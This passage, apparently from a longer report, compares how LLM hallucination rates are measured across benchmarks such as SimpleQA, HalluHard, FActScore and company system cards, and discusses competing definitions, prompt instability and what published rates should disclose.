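| LongFact, concepts, with browsing | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, concepts, from memory | 5.9% | 1.1% |
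| FActScore, with browsing | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| FActScore, from memory | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA, from memory | 46% | 40% |

Without browsing, GPT-5's error rate was less than a fifth of o3's on both long-answer tests. On SimpleQA, the lookup test, it was only 13% lower, so someone who followed only that test would have missed most of the improvement.

Long answers let a model leave out doubtful facts, and OpenAI focused its training on open-ended factual questions. GPT-5 may therefore be much better than o3 at choosing what to include but only slightly better at recalling obscure facts.

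Rates per claim also have a weakness, since a model can lower them by writing less. For example, a biography that gives only a name and an occupation will contain few errors.

### Conversations that need citations

HalluHard's main test also counts claims, but on far harder material. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. One legal question is whether a court can admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two responses, a second language model writes a follow-up question as the user, so every conversation has three questions and three responses.

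The models have to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge extracts the cited claims, searches the web and reads the full sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist exactly as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. Programming responses are scored as a whole, and a response fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function.

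To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. They scored all 200 programming conversations, or 600 responses.

| Model | Medicine (claims) | Research (claims) | Law (claims) | Programming (responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
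| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, web search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines three rates per claim with one rate per response, so it has no simple meaning. The separate columns are more useful.

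These rates measure how often a reader who looked up a citation would find what the model said was there, not the share of the model's statements that are false. The judge fails a true claim if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, or to the right paper with the wrong year. It also fails a claim that the source supports only in part. The rates exclude claims without a citation.

The judge is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research responses. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the sources and 87.9% of the supporting content. The students agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time, so some of these judgments are hard for people too.

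Models that differ greatly on short questions can score similarly on HalluHard. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.5's conditional hallucination rate was 30 points below Gemini 3 Pro's, mainly because Claude declined to answer more often. Without search, their HalluHard averages are less than two points apart. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far more on short questions than in long answers, so a model that often declines on a recall test may not do so in a conversation.

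Familiarity still matters in long answers. GPT-5 without reasoning failed on 29% of its Python responses, compared with 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala, which are much less popular languages.

### What search fixes

On research questions, web search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content lacked support from 83.9% to 29.5%. These failures overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the claims with faulty references from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but go beyond it.

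| Research questions | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim (calculated) | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search halved these unsupported claims for Claude but hardly changed them for GPT-5.2, whose improvement came almost entirely from better references. Fan and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the sources each model used. GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. A model that has seen only a paper's title and a search snippet can cite the paper correctly and still make up details about it.

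A false claim about a real paper is harder for a reader to catch than an invented paper, because checking the claim requires reading the paper, while a quick search can show that a paper doesn't exist.

Search didn't reduce hallucination rates everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming went up slightly, though by too little to distinguish from chance. But models with search answer nearly all short lookup questions correctly.

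### Later turns and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, they found that 4% to 20% of the faulty references in first responses appeared again later. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4% (10 of 256 references), so repeated references can't explain much of any increase in its hallucination rate. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tend to ask for more detail about what the model has just written.

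In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell in later turns. These conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves the model less room to make things up. So the length of a conversation may matter less than whether its questions get harder or easier.

More reasoning had no consistent effect on the hallucination rate either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Both models made more claims and cited more sources as effort increased, so their answers contained more hallucinated claims even where the rate per claim stayed the same.

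### Error rates on ChatGPT prompts

HalluHard's questions are hard by design. To estimate how often ordinary users encounter errors, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. A grading model with web access identified the factual claims and marked minor and major errors. The table compares OpenAI's published results for four models with their SimpleQA error rates.

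| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | SimpleQA questions answered wrongly, no web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 40% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 52% |

On SimpleQA, o3 and the fast version of GPT-5 performed almost the same. On ChatGPT prompts, o3 was nearly twice as likely as the fast version of GPT-5 to make a major error in a response. Browsing explains part of the difference between the two tests, but o3 also did badly on long answers without browsing.

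GPT-5's reasoning version and o3 made a similar number of correct claims per response, but judging from the figures, o3 made more than three times as many incorrect ones. The reasoning version's low rate therefore didn't come from writing much less than o3.

The exact rates are uncertain because people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader only 75% of the time, and a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a 4.5% error rate. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. Comparisons between the four models are more reliable than the rates themselves, since the same grader assessed them all.

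None of the four rates describes ChatGPT as people used it. The product switched automatically between the fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5, and moved users to smaller models once they reached a usage limit. A typical user's error rate depended on how often each version answered, which OpenAI's figures don't cover. OpenAI also doesn't say how many prompts it tested.

### From typical prompts to flagged ones

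For GPT-5.2, OpenAI repeated the test on representative prompts and found the reasoning version about as accurate as its predecessors, or slightly better. For later models, it switched to conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so the new rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the new rates are expected to be much higher than the true rates in ordinary use.

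A test built from flagged conversations also favours a new model. Every conversation contains a mistake by an older model, and some of those mistakes were partly bad luck. A new model that was no better overall would avoid some of them, as the older model might on a second attempt. Users can flag only the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice errors about unfamiliar subjects, so the test probably contains too few errors about obscure facts.

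A model's measured improvement can depend heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT 5.5: The System Card*). OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if a response has 7 claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it has a 52% chance of containing at least one error. If the chance of error per claim falls to 7.7% but the number of claims rises to 9, the chance of at least one error is still 51%.

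For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the specific error that the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The second is easier to interpret because longer answers don't automatically make it worse.

The rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra was less stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That variation is minor for a score of 60%, but a two-point drop roughly halves a rate of 4.2%.

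Astra was well ahead of Sol on both sets of numbers. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gives barely any detail about the test, not even the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the margin of error. Readers also can't treat Astra's 4.2% as a small improvement on GPT-5's 4.5% from the year before, because OpenAI changed the test in between.

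### The same questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tests chatbots independently of the companies that make them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the responses by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

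Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the sensitive civic subjects. The recurring faults were ones that recall tests mostly leave out. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a policy change. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. SimpleQA can't detect outdated answers, because OpenAI accepted only questions whose answers would never change.

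An answer that describes England's rules as if they applied in Scotland may be correct for most people who ask. People could disagree about whether to call it a hallucination, but it could cause a Scottish user to miss out on a benefit or a vote.

Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives Full Fact about 70 answers per question from each chatbot. That is plenty to show whether a chatbot changes its answer from day to day, which a test that asks each question once can't show. But 22 questions are far too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, however many times they are asked.

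### Which test matches which questions

Error rates for GPT-5 range from about 1% to almost 90%, even without the conditional formula that AA-Omniscience uses:

| Task for GPT-5 | Unit counted | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Explain broad concepts from memory (LongFact) | Claims | 1.1% |
| Write biographies from memory (FActScore) | Claims | 3.7% |
| Answer typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing | Claims | 4.5% |
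| Summarize an article (Vectara, current set) | Summaries | above 10% |
| Answer lookup questions from memory (SimpleQA) | Questions | 40% |
| Discuss legal cases with citations, from memory (HalluHard) | Claims | 46.9% |
| Answer expert-level questions from memory (AA-Omniscience) | Questions | 49% |
| Discuss research with citations, from memory (HalluHard) | Claims | 87.3% |

The error rate a person encounters is an average across the kinds of requests they make, weighted by how often they make each kind. Suppose a model gets 1% of claims wrong on familiar subjects and 50% wrong on obscure ones. One user's conversations are 95% familiar and 5% obscure, while another's are split evenly.

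| | Mostly familiar subjects | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 3.5% | 25.5% |
| Share of errors on obscure subjects | 72% | 98% |
| Error rate if the model halves its errors on familiar subjects | 3.0% | 25.3% |
| Error rate if the model halves its errors on obscure subjects | 2.2% | 13.0% |

The headline rate from a hard test would greatly overstate the first user's error rate, which is below one claim in twenty-five. But most of those errors come from the few obscure subjects, so this user gains more from a model that improves on those than from one that improves on familiar ones. A hard test can therefore help someone with mostly easy questions choose between models if its questions resemble the hard ones that person asks, though it can't predict how often they will get a wrong answer.

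Tests on typical prompts come closest to measuring everyday use, but they average over all users. If most people ask a chatbot about recipes, homework and travel, a rate of 4.5% mainly reflects those topics. A lawyer who asks for precedents would learn more from HalluHard's legal questions, where about a third of the cited claims failed even when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could search the web. If the same lawyer pasted in a contract for a summary, Vectara's results would be more relevant.

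## Why there is no agreed hallucination benchmark

A lawyer, a programmer and someone who wants an article summarized need different tests for hallucination. Researchers have not settled on a standard test even for plain factual questions, partly because they disagree about which answers count as hallucinations.

### One answer under several definitions

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the material in the request. It classes an answer that fits the training data but is wrong about the world as a failure of factuality instead. In the paper's example, a user asks a model in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training text ends in September 2023, and it answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but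 it is not a hallucination under the paper's definition. A true answer is a hallucination under that definition if it contradicts a document that the user supplied.

Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they need different solutions. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge, while an outdated model needs new information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

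Outsiders usually can't check an answer against a commercial model's training data. HalluLens therefore uses questions based on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it, and questions about things that don't exist. On the short Wikipedia questions, the test is close to SimpleQA. The definition matters more for popular myths. A model that repeats a myth supported by its training text is not hallucinating, and Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination.

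*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing doubt. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) also exempts statements with qualifying language, but it counts any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. A statement can be unverified just because it cites no source.

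The table applies the three definitions literally to three responses.

| Response | Conflicts with training data or request | Wrong, with no doubt expressed | Unqualified, and wrong or unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo", from the outdated model | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987", when the training data has 1985 | Yes | No | No |
| A true statement, supported by the training data, with no source | No | No | Yes |

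By the last definition, almost every correct answer on SimpleQA would be a hallucination, because the models don't cite sources. The exemption for qualifying language is also broad. Norman and colleagues count advice to consult a healthcare provider as qualifying language, so a model could make every false diagnosis exempt by adding that advice.

Many researchers don't follow the definitions they favour. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

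Even with a shared definition, some responses would be hard to mark, such as those that contain several vague claims. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites Kees van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) on this problem and avoids it in its own theorem by treating errors as an abstract set, but a tester has to mark real responses.

Errors also differ in severity, but a yes-or-no label counts them all equally. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a system that summarizes a medical consultation. If the system wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient could get the wrong care, whereas wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably does little harm.

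### The same score from different answers

Even when the definition and the questions are fixed, a model's answers can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the facts. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (*Rethinking Hallucinations*, 2026) measured this with 16 open-weight models and eight multiple-choice tests. They shuffled the answer options in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, shuffled the worked examples before each question in TruthfulQA, and used software to paraphrase the text in Wiki-FACTOR, which is based on Wikipedia.

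They then calculated the share of questions on which a model's choice changed at least once, which they call the test's ambiguity. They call the general problem prompt multiplicity.

| Model and test | Average accuracy | Choice changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 35% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, Wiki-FACTOR | 46% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39% | 17% |

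Accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points, because gains and losses cancelled out. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions right with the options in one order. With another order, it gets 15 of those wrong and 15 others right. Its accuracy is still 35%, but it is right both times on only 20 questions. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, where accuracy was typically 25–30%, models gave consistently correct answers to only 15–20% of the questions.

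Ambiguity somewhat overstates the problem, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt changes the answer, and every extra prompt is another chance for that to happen. If nine of ten prompts produce the same choice, the question is ambiguous, although two prompts picked at random would agree about 80% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate this rate of agreement for each question, and treat an answer as stable if the rate is at least 80%.

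Asking the same question with the options in different orders makes it possible to separate random guesses from stable misconceptions. In one Med-HALT question, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B picked different treatments depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version of the same model picked tetracycline every time, which is the wrong answer and a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would treat the two models' errors as equivalent.

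A user may expose a guess by rephrasing the question, but this won't expose a misconception. Automatic detectors have the same weakness. Ganesh and colleagues tested four that rely on signs of uncertainty, and these separated stable answers from unstable ones much more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as expected from a test of misconceptions, while Med-HALT produced far more guesses.

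Giving the model Wikipedia passages made more answers consistently correct, but it also turned some stable errors into unstable ones. Rewording a question could retrieve a different passage, which changed the model's answer.

Kim and colleagues divide errors differently, by asking the question again with other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", on the grounds that the model had the knowledge. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation". The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings.

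However, a model can pass this test with a lucky guess. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The terminology is also unsettled, since other researchers use "confabulation" for random guesses. Yarin Gal co-wrote both the paper by Kim and colleagues and one of the papers that Ganesh and colleagues cite for that usage.

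The instability that Ganesh and colleagues found may be smaller in current models. They tested models no newer than Llama 3, released in 2024, and required them to choose an option even when they could only guess. Jackson and colleagues' ten runs of AA-Omniscience don't show whether the instability has shrunk, because a net score, like accuracy, can stay steady while individual answers change.

### Tests that wear out

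Benchmarks need corrections, which make old and new scores hard to compare. By 2025, Bang and colleagues considered TruthfulQA saturated because its questions had entered models' training data. They also found incorrect reference answers and metrics that penalized models too heavily. Correcting such faults can change scores, as it did for some models on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on AA-Omniscience v1.1 are not directly comparable with those on the original.

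Even scores on identical tasks sometimes can't be compared. Artificial Analysis and the data company Surge AI both run GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, on the same set of tasks. But they prepare the documents differently and use different models as judges, so Artificial Analysis advises against comparing their results.

Readers can easily mistake a change of test for a change in models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the 15 best models on Vectara's leaderboard, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the top models a year earlier. The report notes that the two years cover different models. Vectara's switch to longer and harder articles probably also explains much of the rise.

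HalluLens deals with leaked test questions by generating new ones for each evaluation, so that memorizing an old set doesn't help. This only works if every new set is equally hard, and HalluLens acknowledges that changing the questions can make results harder to reproduce.

### What the companies report

Stanford HAI compared the published results for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers reported results on the same well-known tests of ability, such as GPQA for science and SWE-bench Verified for programming. But most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsible AI, including SimpleQA. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine.

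A blank entry doesn't mean that a company did no testing. Developers run their own evaluations, but they rarely publish results on a common set of tests. The main hallucination results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published for some recent models show how little overlap there is:

| Model | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | SimpleQA, LongFact, FActScore and typical ChatGPT prompts | Wrong answers, wrong claims and responses with a major error |
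| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error | Responses with any error, and responses that repeat the flagged one |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Public questions from AA-Omniscience | Net score |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy |

Someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 can't compare these figures and has to rely on an outside tester. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's newest test, because it uses private conversations. Companies often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA first, a use its creators did not intend.

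Outside testers don't supply a common scale either. Stanford HAI presents results from both Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience, where hallucination rates range from 22% to 94%, and warns that the two scales are not comparable. But its chapter's opening summary sets that range beside a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%, as if both came from one benchmark. The GPT-4o figures come from KaBLE, which tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief.

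### Competing remedies

Norman and colleagues want benchmarks that anyone can inspect and rerun, with experts involved from the start. Developers who can't test a model privately have to keep submitting versions to a public leaderboard, which tempts them to tune for the score. In a 2015 contest, one team submitted 200 models, more than all other entrants combined. Norman and colleagues also argue that people without expertise in a field don't know which questions matter.

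They base that argument partly on their experience with 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones from public sources and consulted a physician only for the answers. They concluded that a hallucination measure lacks validity unless experts are involved from the start. That is plausible, but 64 questions in two fields are weak evidence for a rule about all benchmarks.

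The main objection to open benchmarks is that published questions end up in training data. AA-Omniscience limits this risk by keeping most of its questions private. Expert questions are also expensive and can still contain errors, as Humanity's Last Exam showed.

Other researchers accept that different uses need different tests. Bang and colleagues want separate benchmarks for hallucination and factuality. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would keep one broad definition but have test designers specify what counts as true, what information the model can see, and which source prevails when sources conflict.

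Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might accept it as true. Both could be right under their own rules, and publishing the rules of a test would make the disagreement visible. Liu and colleagues also propose tests set in artificial worlds, such as games or simulated databases, where the tester knows every fact and needs no human labels.

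When there are many tests, a company can publish the results that make its model look best, and readers have to work out which result applies. Tests set in artificial worlds make it clear which statements are true, but a model that describes a game board accurately may still invent drug doses.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that new hallucination tests will have little influence while the benchmarks that developers care about most reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it reviews, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that admits ignorance might earn 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

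The researchers would therefore add open rubrics to mainstream benchmarks, so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Questions with stated penalties are unlike real conversations, and adding them would make new scores incomparable with old ones. The benchmarks' owners would also have to agree on the penalties. Penalizing wrong answers on a mathematics test rewards a model for saying that it can't solve a problem, but this may not stop it from inventing a court case when asked about law.

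Some mainstream tests have started to count hallucinations. Artificial Analysis gives the conditional hallucination rate a small weight in its Intelligence Index. In its version of Harvey LAB, a test of legal work, a task scores zero if the result contains any material hallucination. Counting only material hallucinations partly addresses Reiter's point about severity. But a task that fails for any other reason also scores zero, so there is still no extra penalty for making something up on a task the model would have failed anyway.

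### What a reported rate should state

Researchers can make their results easier to interpret without agreeing on a benchmark. Most of the confusion over published hallucination rates comes from details that testers have but don't report.

| Detail to publish | Reason |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers | Readers can calculate every formula from these four numbers |
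| Where the questions came from, and which ones the tester removed | Keeping only questions that models fail raises the error rate |
| The exact instructions about guessing and abstaining | The same model can guess or decline depending on the wording |
| Web search, supplied documents and reasoning settings | A score with search mostly measures something other than recall |
| The grader, its version and how often it agrees with people | A low error rate may be smaller than the grader's own error rate |
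| The test's version, and how many wordings of each question it used | Revisions break comparisons, and a single wording hides unstable answers |
| Results for easy, medium and hard questions separately | An overall rate depends on the mix of questions |

To avoid selection bias, testers should define the difficulty bands by something other than the performance of the models they are comparing. Wikipedia page views are an imperfect measure of difficulty, but they are the same for every model.

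If a benchmark reported results separately for each difficulty band, readers could weight each band by how often they ask questions of that kind. Each band would need enough questions to give a useful result, since splitting a 1,000-question test into three bands leaves a margin of error of up to about five percentage points in each.
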